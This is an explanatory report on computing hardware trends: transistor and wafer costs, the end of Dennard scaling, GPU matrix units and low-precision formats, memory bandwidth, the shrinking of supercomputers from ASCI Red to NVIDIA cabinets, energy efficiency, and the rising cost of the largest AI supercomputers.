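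Whether the 2-nanometre node makes transistors cheaper depends on which report of wafer prices is right. TrendForce relays one report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs 50% more than a 3-nanometre one, and another that it costs 10 to 20% more. If yields are equal, the cost per transistor falls only if the number of transistors per wafer rises by a larger percentage than the wafer price. According to PhoneArena, a 50% increase would make this the first major node change to raise the cost per transistor. Design & Reuse also places the turning point in transistor cost at 2 nanometres, more than a decade after the date Or-Bach gives.

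The evidence is much stronger for a slowdown than for any particular end date. Prices on older nodes are now also rising. Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* relays a report of increases that include the 28-nanometre node, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes Taiwanese designers preparing for rises of 10% to more than 20% across several manufacturers. A buyer who stays on the same node would then pay more for the same transistors.

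### Faster transistors and the end of Dennard scaling

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. When a transistor became 30% shorter, it switched in 30% less time, so the processor's clock, which sets the pace of its steps, could run about 40% faster. The transistor also used half the power and took up half the area, so each square millimetre of the chip gave off no more heat than before.

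The power used in switching is roughly proportional to capacitance (the charge a circuit holds at a given voltage) × voltage² × clock frequency. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage are reduced to 0.7 of their former values, capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value, and frequency can rise to 1.43 times its former value. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49, of the power it used before. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, and do nearly three times as much switching per second without overheating.

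The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004. Flamm notes that Intel's fastest chips stayed at about 4 gigahertz, or 4 billion clock ticks a second, for many years. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower. Intel's desktop processors got faster at single tasks with whole numbers by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004 and 17% from 2005 to 2016. Transistors kept getting cheaper for most of that last period, but shrinking them alone no longer made software run much faster.

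### Parallel and specialised processors

Designers first used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only if the software can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (serial share + parallel share ÷ number of cores)

If 5% of a program has to run one step at a time, 100 cores make it about 17 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. Heat is another limit. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment to avoid overheating.

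Graphics chips suit problems with very little work that must be done one step after another. They apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once, so they can devote more of their transistors to arithmetic and fewer to managing instructions. In 2017, NVIDIA specialized its chips further by adding Tensor Cores, units that only multiply and add matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the computation in a neural network.

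Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the first version of the matrix unit, which multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one clock tick. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary core did one of each per tick. The matrix unit also moves less data. It reads three matrices of 16 numbers each, 48 in all, whereas 64 separate steps with three inputs each would read 192. Later versions handle larger matrices and do more work per tick.

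A comparison with AMD gives a rough idea of how much these units added. In 2017 NVIDIA's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits, while their speeds at 32 bits were close. AMD introduced its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 16 bits. The chips differed in other ways, so the matrix units may not account for the whole 2017 gap. Still, the gap is consistent with Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

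Designers get a large jump in speed when they first add specialised units to a chip, but they cannot repeat it. The units also take up space that could serve other purposes. NVIDIA has cut back on 64-bit units, and in 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit calculations. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, NVIDIA's best GPU of 2025, is faster than that year's top CPUs but uses two to three times as much power and costs almost five times as much.

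### Fewer bits per number

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16. The savings in a chip are usually smaller, because wiring and other parts don't shrink as quickly. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of a matrix unit. Halving the bits also halves the memory each number needs.

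The number of bits used to store a number can be halved only a few times. A 16-bit pattern can represent 65,536 different values, an 8-bit pattern 256 and a 4-bit pattern 16. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, with two possible values. Some 4-bit formats cover a wider range by giving a group of numbers a shared scaling factor, but they still cannot record fine differences between the numbers in a group.

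Shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which would make a chip about eight times as fast if each halving doubled its speed. Further gains from shorter numbers will be much harder to find, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that the improvement could continue. The gain is also limited to software that tolerates the lost accuracy, as many AI models do.

### Larger chips and multi-die chips

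A chip can be faster just because it contains more silicon. But the extra silicon costs money, so doubling a chip's size may double its speed without improving its performance per dollar.

Larger chips can be worse value because they are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a chip. Suppose defects fall at random, with an average of one for every 10 square centimetres. A chip of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having no defects (e^(−0.8)), and a chip half that size has a 67% chance (e^(−0.4)). A wafer therefore yields about 50% more usable silicon if the manufacturer cuts it into the smaller chips. Companies recover some of the loss by switching off damaged sections and selling the chip as a cheaper model.

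A single piece of silicon, called a die, also has a maximum size, because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. This is known as the reticle limit. NVIDIA's largest dies had come close to it, so in 2024 the company joined two dies with a very fast link in its Blackwell generation. It had put several dies on one board before, as in the K80, but with a much slower connection between them.

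Joining dies lets manufacturers use smaller ones, which have better yields. They can also make each die on the node that suits it best, which helps now that SRAM has stopped shrinking and wafers on newer nodes cost more. According to Tom's Hardware, the drawbacks are higher power use, difficult engineering and expensive packaging that is often in short supply.

Multi-die GPUs can make progress look faster than it is. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a multi-die GPU as a single chip, so part of the rise in speed per GPU comes from having more silicon in each one. Dividing speed by price corrects for this, as long as the price includes all the dies.

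### Learning by producing

Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. Engineers trace defects to particular machines or steps, adjust them and waste fewer wafers. If the yield, the share of chips that work, rises from 40% to 80%, the cost of each good chip halves, even though the wafer costs the same. According to Flamm, the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, but yields also rose, so the cost of usable silicon grew more slowly.

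Economists often describe learning as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time total output doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a company that has made 16 times as many chips has doubled its output four times, and its unit cost is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of what it was. Each doubling requires as many new chips as the company has made in its whole history, so costs fall steadily only while production grows very fast. Yield also can't exceed 100%, and much of the learning has to be repeated with a new node.

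Experience making a single product seems to explain little of the long decline in computing costs. Apart from changes in profit margins, almost all of the drop in Intel's processor prices between 1993 and 1999 came from new and better chips, and very little came from the falling production cost of each model. AI chip prices show a similar pattern, though they are only indirect evidence of costs. Epoch AI's price for NVIDIA's H100 fell 13% between 2023 and 2025, while a buyer who moved to the newer GB300 got 2.3 times as much performance per dollar.

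Industry-wide learning is harder to separate from the other causes because it helps to produce them. Better computers, for example, make it cheaper to design the chips used in the next generation of computers. Manufacturers and their suppliers also learned to coordinate. Flamm credits a shared industry plan that began in the United States in the early 1990s with helping to shorten the time between nodes from three years to two.

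### Why memory lags behind

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of 16-bit calculations on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size has doubled every 3.3 years and memory bandwidth every 3.4. The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it receives from memory has therefore doubled about every two and a half years.

Main memory consists of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Manufacturers make DRAM and processors on separate wafers with different processes, so DRAM does not benefit from every advance in logic chips. Bandwidth also depends on how many wires connect the memory to the processor and how fast signals travel along them. Flamm's price data show that progress in DRAM slowed sharply. Korean export prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years.

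When NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth among its GPUs more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second, although the first version held half as much data as the largest older boards. GPUs with this memory also cost more. Memory size and bandwidth per dollar have grown at similar rates in GPUs with and without it.

Memory speed matters less when a program reuses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with 1,000 rows takes about 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, counting the result, so each number moved between memory and the processor can support hundreds of operations. Adding two lists takes one operation for every three numbers moved, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Much of AI training resembles the matrix multiplication. Generating text for a single user is closer to adding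 lists, because the chip has to load the model's numbers for each new word or fragment and does little arithmetic with each one.

### From the P100 to the GB300

In Epoch AI's comparison, NVIDIA's GB300 has 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar.

Performance here means Epoch AI's score, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits used in each operation. The P100 does about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 300 trillion. A GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a score of 60,000 trillion, or 200 times as much. The gain in operations per second alone is almost 800-fold.

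Shorter numbers still contribute a little to the result. The score cancels their advantage only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, but the B300, the same generation of GPU in a different server, runs 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. This raises its score by about 55%. Without that extra gain, the improvement from the P100 to the GB300 would be about 130-fold in performance and 24-fold in performance per dollar. The per-dollar improvement would then be 42% a year, compared with 49% in Epoch AI's version.

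NVIDIA's specifications allow a rough split of the rest. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a die of 610 square millimetres. The GB300's GPU has 208 billion on two dies, each close to the reticle limit, with a total area of roughly 1,650 square millimetres.

| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon | 2.7 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5 |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor | 9.5 |
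| Extra speed at 4 bits | 1.55 |
| Total gain in performance | 200 |

The third factor comes mostly from matrix units and partly from higher clock speeds. It is what remains after the other factors are accounted for, so any error in them affects it too. Learning has no row because it lowers the cost of a chip without changing its specifications.

The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors for 5.5 times the price, or about 2.5 times as many per dollar. Each transistor also delivers 15 times the performance. So most of the 37-fold gain came from chip design, including the extra speed at 4 bits, and a much smaller part came from cheaper transistors. The finished product's price per transistor fell about 10% a year, less than half the rate Flamm gives for manufacturing costs before the slowdown, but that price also includes memory and NVIDIA's profit.

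Wafer prices suggest that silicon got somewhat cheaper per transistor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports that a 2-nanometre wafer costs over $30,000, about twice the price at 4 or 5 nanometres, the GB300's generation. If the P100's wafers cost close to $5,000, the price of a wafer tripled between the two chips while transistors per square millimetre rose fivefold. Each transistor would then have cost about 40% less, before inflation and any difference in yield. This result does not fit well with Shah's flat line, but it relies on leaked prices and only two chips.

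The improvement is much smaller for work limited by memory. The P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second. The B300 has 270 gigabytes and about 8,000 gigabytes a second. At the GB300's price, that is about three times the capacity and twice the bandwidth per dollar. A program that loads each 16-bit number from memory and uses it once would run about twice as fast for the same money, not 37 times. If it can use 4-bit numbers instead, the gain is about eightfold, because each byte transferred holds four times as many.

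## How supercomputers shrink

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a cooling system has to carry that heat away. The size of a machine therefore follows a rough rule:

volume = speed × energy per operation ÷ heat removed per unit of volume

A computer's power use in watts is its speed in FLOP/s multiplied by the joules it uses per FLOP. If engineers halve the energy per operation, a machine of the same speed gives off half as much heat and can fit in half the space. If they also remove twice as much heat from each cabinet, it can fit in a quarter of the space. Memory and wiring also take up room, so a machine may be larger than this rule suggests.

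### Energy per operation

The best-known measurement of computers' electrical efficiency covers machines from 1946 to 2009. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of their performance data came from Nordhaus. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a pattern now called Koomey's law.

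The energy efficiency of computers began improving long before the microchip. Between 1946 and 1958, when computers ran on vacuum tubes, it doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes unreliable, so designers had a strong reason to save power. Around 1960, as transistors replaced tubes, the most efficient computers on sale did about a hundred times as much work per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Later gains came mainly from smaller transistors.

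Progress has since slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey re-examines the 2011 data and finds a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. He attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling. Figures from the chip designer AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend. Over ten years, efficiency would increase 83-fold at the original rate but only 14-fold at the later one.

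Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the energy efficiency of the best machines doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The data cover 9,682 machines from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Speed grew faster than efficiency over the same period, doubling every 1.85 years, so the power these machines need rose by roughly 7% a year.

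*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. Efficiency rose faster for a few years after 2019, as more of the efficient machines used GPUs, but the last lists in the study showed no significant improvement.

Dividing a machine's power by its speed gives the energy it uses per operation. Intel built ASCI Red, the first computer to exceed 1 teraFLOP/s, for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Mattson and Henry report a LINPACK speed of 1.34 teraFLOP/s in 1997 in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, and Tech Monitor gives a peak power of 850 kilowatts. ASCI Red therefore used about 630 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation.

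In 2008, Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first machine to exceed 1 petaFLOP/s. IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier* puts its efficiency at 437 million operations a second per watt, or 2.3 nanojoules per operation. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 1 exaFLOP/s in 2022. It ran at 1,353 petaFLOP/s on 24.6 megawatts, or 0.018 nanojoules per operation, according to the June 2025 TOP500 figures in Simon's *Exponential Technologies* (2025). Energy per operation fell about 280-fold in the 11 years between ASCI Red and Roadrunner, and about 130-fold in the 14 years between Roadrunner and Frontier. All three machines were doing 64-bit arithmetic.

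AI chips use far less energy per operation, largely because they work with shorter numbers. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI training and inference* lists 700 watts and 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits for the H100, and 1,200 watts and 2,500 teraFLOP/s for each GPU in the newer GB200. Those ratings imply 0.71 and 0.48 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. These figures cover only the GPU, while the supercomputer figures include processors, memory and network.

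By these ratings, the GB200 does about 1.5 times as much work per watt as the H100. NVIDIA advertises 25 times as much performance at the same power, but for whole systems running a very large language model. That figure also includes gains from faster links between the chips and from using 4-bit numbers.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the fall in energy per operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to the picojoule range today, and cites a floor of about 0.1 picojoules for current transistor technology. This floor depends heavily on the number format. At 4 bits, the GB200's ratings already work out to 0.12 picojoules per operation.

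### Heat

Engineers have also learned to build cabinets that handle more power and heat. ASCI Red's peak power averaged 10 kilowatts for each of its 85 cabinets. IBM's efficiency figure for Roadrunner implies a total of 2.35 megawatts, or about 8 kilowatts for each of its 288 racks. The GB200 NVL72 is a single cabinet whose 72 GPUs alone use 86 kilowatts, at 1,200 watts each.

NVIDIA cools these cabinets with liquid because air can hardly remove that much heat from so small a space. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15°C, so removing 86 kilowatts would require nearly 5 cubic metres of air a second through one cabinet. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per unit of volume for the same rise in temperature, so about 1.4 litres a second would be enough.

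Older supercomputers needed a lot of equipment to chill air. ASCI Red had 300 tons of air conditioning, according to Tech Monitor. This is probably cooling capacity, not weight, since 300 tons of refrigeration remove about 1,050 kilowatts of heat, slightly more than the machine's peak power. A supercomputing building at Los Alamos National Laboratory used 84 air-conditioning units to supply air at about 13°C. NVIDIA's newest cabinet, the Vera Rubin NVL72, accepts cooling water at 45°C, so in most climates outside air can cool the water without refrigeration.

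Shrinking a computer usually raises its power per kilogram, even though each transistor uses less power. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) describes this pattern across several generations of computers. ASCI Red weighed 44 tons and used about 20 watts per kilogram at its peak. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA released in 2025, weighs 1.2 kilograms and has a 240-watt power supply, so it can use up to 200 watts per kilogram. The rise is not steady. Roadrunner weighed 500,000 pounds, according to CRN's *IBM's Roadrunner Supercomputer Sets World-Record Speed*, and used only about 10 watts per kilogram.

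### Memory and wiring

Memory has shrunk more slowly than arithmetic. ASCI Red had 594 gigabytes, or 0.33 bytes per FLOP/s of peak speed. Roadrunner had 80 terabytes, or 0.06 bytes per FLOP/s. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the June 2025 TOP500 list, has 11,136 nodes with about 550 gigabytes each, or 0.002 bytes per FLOP/s.

A new machine as fast as an old one tends to have much less memory. A single H100 is many times as fast as ASCI Red, but its 80 gigabytes cannot hold a problem that filled the memory of the older machine. Fitting the whole problem in GPU memory would take eight H100s, even if the program used only a small fraction of their speed.

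The processors in a supercomputer also have to exchange data, and the links between them take up space. ASCI Red arranged its processors in a grid, and each router passed data to its neighbours at up to 800 megabytes a second per connection. Roadrunner needed 57 miles of optical fibre for its 10,000 connections. In the GB200 cabinet, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, more than 2,000 times the rate of an ASCI Red connection.

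Short distances help make such speeds practical, because copper wires can carry very fast signals only a few metres. Packing the GPUs into one cabinet keeps the wires short, but a single NVL72 cabinet still contains two miles of cable, divided among 5,000 copper cables, according to Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware. Tech Monitor reports the same length for all of ASCI Red.

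### From a room to a desk

The table follows three nominal speeds from the first supercomputer that reached them to a much smaller product.

| Nominal speed | Machine | Year | Price | Space | Power | Speed and number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 teraFLOP/s | ASCI Red | 1997 | $55 million | 1,600 sq ft (150 m²) | 850 kW | 1.34 teraFLOP/s, 64-bit, measured |
| 1 teraFLOP/s | NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | $26,000 in 2025 | One card or module | 0.7 kW | 34 teraFLOP/s, 64-bit, theoretical |
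| 1 petaFLOP/s | Roadrunner | 2008 | About $120 million | 6,000 sq ft (560 m²) | 2,350 kW | 1.026 petaFLOP/s, 64-bit, measured |
| 1 petaFLOP/s | DGX Spark | 2025 | About $4,000 at launch | 15 × 15 cm | 0.24 kW | 1 petaFLOP/s, 4-bit, theoretical, with sparsity |
| 1 exaFLOP/s | Frontier | 2022 | – | – | 24,600 kW | 1.353 exaFLOP/s, 64-bit, measured |
| 1 exaFLOP/s | GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | – | One cabinet | At least 86 kW | 1.44 exaFLOP/s, 4-bit, theoretical, with sparsity |

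ASCI Red's price and floor space come from Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. Sources differ on the machine's size, partly because Sandia later upgraded it. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* lists 104 cabinets occupying 2,500 square feet. Roadrunner's floor space comes from Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (2008). Its price comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* (2008) and covers all phases of the project. NVIDIA has raised the DGX Spark's price since launch.

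The teraFLOP/s comparison is fairly sound because both speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic. ASCI Red's theoretical peak was 1.8 teraFLOP/s, and one H100 is rated at 19 times that speed. A teraFLOP/s of peak 64-bit speed cost about $31 million in ASCI Red and about $765 in an H100 bought in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the H100 figure excludes the server around the chip.

The petaFLOP/s and exaFLOP/s comparisons are much less fair. Roadrunner and Frontier set their records by solving a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and the records are measured speeds. Roadrunner's was 74.5% of its theoretical peak. The ratings of the DGX Spark and the GB200 cabinet are theoretical peaks for 4-bit numbers, and they assume sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's version of sparsity requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero. The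 ratings count the operations skipped because of these zeros as if the chip had done them.

### The comparison at equal precision

Without sparsity, the GB200 cabinet's 4-bit speed halves to 720 petaFLOP/s. At 64 bits it is 2.88 petaFLOP/s, one five-hundredth of the advertised figure. About 470 such cabinets, running at their theoretical peak, would match Frontier's measured speed. Their GPUs would use about 41 megawatts at full rated power, compared with Frontier's 24.6. For 64-bit work, NVIDIA's advertised "exascale computer in a single rack" therefore seems less efficient than Frontier.

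| NVIDIA cabinet | 4-bit speed without sparsity | 64-bit speed | Cabinets needed to match Frontier at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 720 petaFLOP/s | 2.88 petaFLOP/s | 470 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,080 petaFLOP/s | 0.10 petaFLOP/s | 13,500 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2,520 petaFLOP/s | 2.40 petaFLOP/s | 560 |

Rubin may be faster at some 64-bit work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* includes a specification table that also lists 14.4 petaFLOP/s per cabinet for 64-bit matrix multiplication. Rubin probably reaches this speed by combining several lower-precision calculations. LINPACK consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so at that speed 94 cabinets might match Frontier. NVIDIA's current specifications don't include the 14.4 petaFLOP/s figure.

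Roadrunner is a better measure of how far supercomputers have shrunk. Its theoretical peak was about 1.38 petaFLOP/s. Each GPU in a GB200 cabinet peaks at 40 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 35 of them would match it. They would fill half a cabinet, and the GPUs alone would use about 42 kilowatts. Roadrunner filled 288 racks, so the number of cabinets needed for that peak has fallen almost 600-fold in 16 years.

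The power needed has fallen by a factor of about 56, and each cabinet now handles more than ten times as much heat. Under the rule at the start of this section, these factors multiply to give the reduction by a factor of almost 600. The drop in power corresponds to efficiency doubling about every 2.8 years, close to Koomey's rate for the years after 2000.

The half-cabinet would still have much less memory than Roadrunner. NVIDIA lists 372 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for each pair of GPUs, so 35 GPUs would have about 6.5 terabytes, compared with Roadrunner's 80. The accompanying processors would add about 8 terabytes of slower memory.

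### What the DGX Spark can do

The DGX Spark is about the size of a thick paperback, at 15 × 15 × 5 centimetres. NVIDIA rates it at "up to 1 PFLOP" and states in a footnote that this is a theoretical 4-bit speed with sparsity. Without sparsity, it would be about 500 teraFLOP/s. If its speed falls at higher precision as the GB200's does, its 16-bit speed without sparsity would be about 125 teraFLOP/s.

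NVIDIA's specifications don't list a 64-bit speed for the DGX Spark. In the GB200 cabinet, 64-bit arithmetic is 250 times slower than 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and in the GB300 it is 10,800 times slower. Applying those ratios to the DGX Spark gives a range of 0.05 to 2 teraFLOP/s. This estimate is rough because the DGX Spark uses a different chip, but even the top of the range is only close to ASCI Red's peak in 1997 and far below Roadrunner's.

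ASCI Red also had more memory and could read it faster. Each of its 4,536 compute nodes could read 533 megabytes a second, for a total of 2.4 terabytes a second.

| | ASCI Red (1997) | DGX Spark (2025) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 594 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 2,400 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Power | 850 kW | 0.24 kW | 0.7 kW |

The DGX Spark has less than a quarter of ASCI Red's memory and about a ninth of its bandwidth. A program that reads a lot of data but does little arithmetic on each number could therefore run faster on the 1997 machine, if its work divided well among thousands of processors. ASCI Red could do six operations in the time it took to read one 64-bit number from memory. The DGX Spark can do about 900 in the time it takes to read one 4-bit number, so it needs software that uses each number many times.

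The DGX Spark is still suited to its purpose. Its memory can hold an AI model with up to about 250 billion 4-bit numbers if little else is running, and no ordinary graphics card can hold a model that large. But the computer can read its full memory only about twice a second, so a model that filled the memory and used all of it for each new word or fragment would produce about two of them a second. Notebookcheck reports benchmarks in which the DGX Spark was no faster than a single high-end graphics card, and describes its large memory as the advantage.

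### From first place to last

The time a supercomputer stays on the TOP500 list is another measure of how quickly a fast machine becomes ordinary. ASCI Red took first place in June 1997 with 1.07 teraFLOP/s and appeared on 17 lists over eight years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* describes it as still one of the 500 fastest when it was retired. But Sandia had upgraded it with faster processors, and at its original speed it would have dropped off the list sooner.

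Roadrunner was shut down before it could fall to the bottom of the TOP500 list. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Los Alamos retired it in March 2013, less than five years after its record, and relied instead on Cielo, a smaller and more efficient machine that cost $54 million. By June 2025, the last machine on the list ran at 2.31 petaFLOP/s, more than twice Roadrunner's record speed.

The time a leading machine takes to fall to last place depends on how far ahead it is and how fast the list is improving:

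years from first to last = doublings between last and first place × doubling time

In June 1993 the fastest machine on the list was 141 times as fast as the slowest, a gap of 7.1 doublings. The speed of first place doubled about every 1.1 years between 1997 and 2008, and at that rate the gap amounts to about eight years, close to the time ASCI Red spent on the list. By June 2025 the fastest machine was 754 times as fast as the slowest, a gap of 9.6 doublings. The speed of first place had doubled only every 1.6 years since 2008, so the gap amounted to about 15 years.

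On this estimate, the lag has nearly doubled because the gap is wider and progress is slower. *Green HPC* (2024) cites a 2015 study by the TOP500's founders that also found that progress slowed starting in 2008. This estimate of the lag assumes that last place improves as fast as first place. If it improves more slowly, machines will take even longer to drop out.

The same speed takes several more years to reach a single computer under a desk. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 2.05 years at best. Projecting that rate back from the H100's 34 teraFLOP/s in 2022 puts a single GPU at 1 teraFLOP/s around 2012, 15 years after ASCI Red's record and seven years after its last appearance on the list. Such a GPU could fit in a workstation, but was too specialised and expensive for most personal computers.

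Roadrunner's speed is taking longer to reach desktop computers. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU peaks at 33 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so 18 years after Roadrunner's record, matching its peak would still take about 42 of these GPUs. Newer chips may not lower that number, because 64-bit speed has stalled in NVIDIA's AI chips. For work that can use 4-bit numbers, a desktop computer offered a nominal petaFLOP/s 17 years after the record.

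### Bell's law

Gordon Bell, an engineer who designed minicomputers at Digital Equipment Corporation, observed in 1972 that a new and cheaper class of computer appears about every ten years. Mainframes filled rooms in the 1960s, minicomputers fitted in a cabinet in the 1970s, and personal computers fitted on a desk in the 1980s. Laptops, smartphones and small wireless sensors followed. Each class usually starts out slower than the existing ones, but its low price and small size bring in new users, programs and manufacturers.

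Bell's law depends on what designers do with technical progress. They can make a computer faster at the same price, as makers of personal computers did for decades, or make it smaller and cheaper at about the same speed. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 1.5 years, a machine of a given speed costs about a hundredth as much after ten years, so quite different buyers can afford it.

Designers of battery-powered devices have a similar choice. A more efficient chip can make a laptop faster without shortening its battery life, or let a sensor do the same job with less power. Koomey and colleagues point out that batteries improved much more slowly than chips, so portable computers depended on doing more work with the same energy. Laptops used a third to a fifth as much power as comparable desktops. The number of portable computers in use rose from 32 million in 1996 to 414 million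 in 2008, and laptops outsold desktops for the first time in 2009.

Phones and laptops spend most of their time idle or asleep, so peak efficiency matters less for them than for supercomputers. Koomey found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, as designers cut the power computers draw when idle. These devices could therefore keep improving quickly even though the energy per calculation was falling more slowly.

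Bell's law is less precise than Koomey's or Moore's because people can disagree about what counts as a new class of computer and when it began. New classes should also appear more slowly when the underlying trends slow. At the rate Koomey found after 2000, an efficiency gain that once took ten years takes almost 17.

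## Why the largest AI machines cost more each year

The largest AI machines have nearly doubled in cost each year because their owners' demand for speed has grown faster than the price of speed has fallen. If a dollar buys 30% more speed each year, an owner who wants 2.5 times the speed of last year's machine pays about 1.9 times as much.

### Growth since 2019

The main evidence comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, the TOP500 list and records of AI models. If a machine's owner had not published its cost or power use, they estimated it from the number and type of chips. They fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

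| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |

Speed has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so speed per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year, doubling every two and a half years. That is close to the rate for GPUs alone. Combining the extremes of the intervals for speed and cost gives a range of 1.14 to 1.5 a year.

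Comparing individual machines can suggest that speed per dollar has grown much more slowly than the fitted rates imply. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in today's money. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was 57 times as fast and cost 35 times as much, so speed per dollar was only 1.6 times as high after six years. The fitted rates would give a gain of about five times. Discounts may explain part of the gap, since public projects often pay less for hardware and the $7 billion cost of Colossus is an estimate.

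The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. It covers the largest machines better, including about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, but a few large undisclosed machines could still change the estimated growth rates.

### More chips at higher prices

In the largest AI machines, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so total speed grew by a factor of about 2.5. Speed per chip rose faster in these machines than in AI chips generally, where it grew by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16 bits, probably because the owners of the largest machines buy the best chips available.

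Faster chips also cost more. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and the number of chips by a factor of 1.6, so the cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, rose about 20% a year. By the same calculation, power per chip rose 25% a year.

### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended these trends to June 2030. The leading machine would then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. It would be a hundred times as fast as Colossus for 29 times the price. The building would cost roughly another $90 billion.

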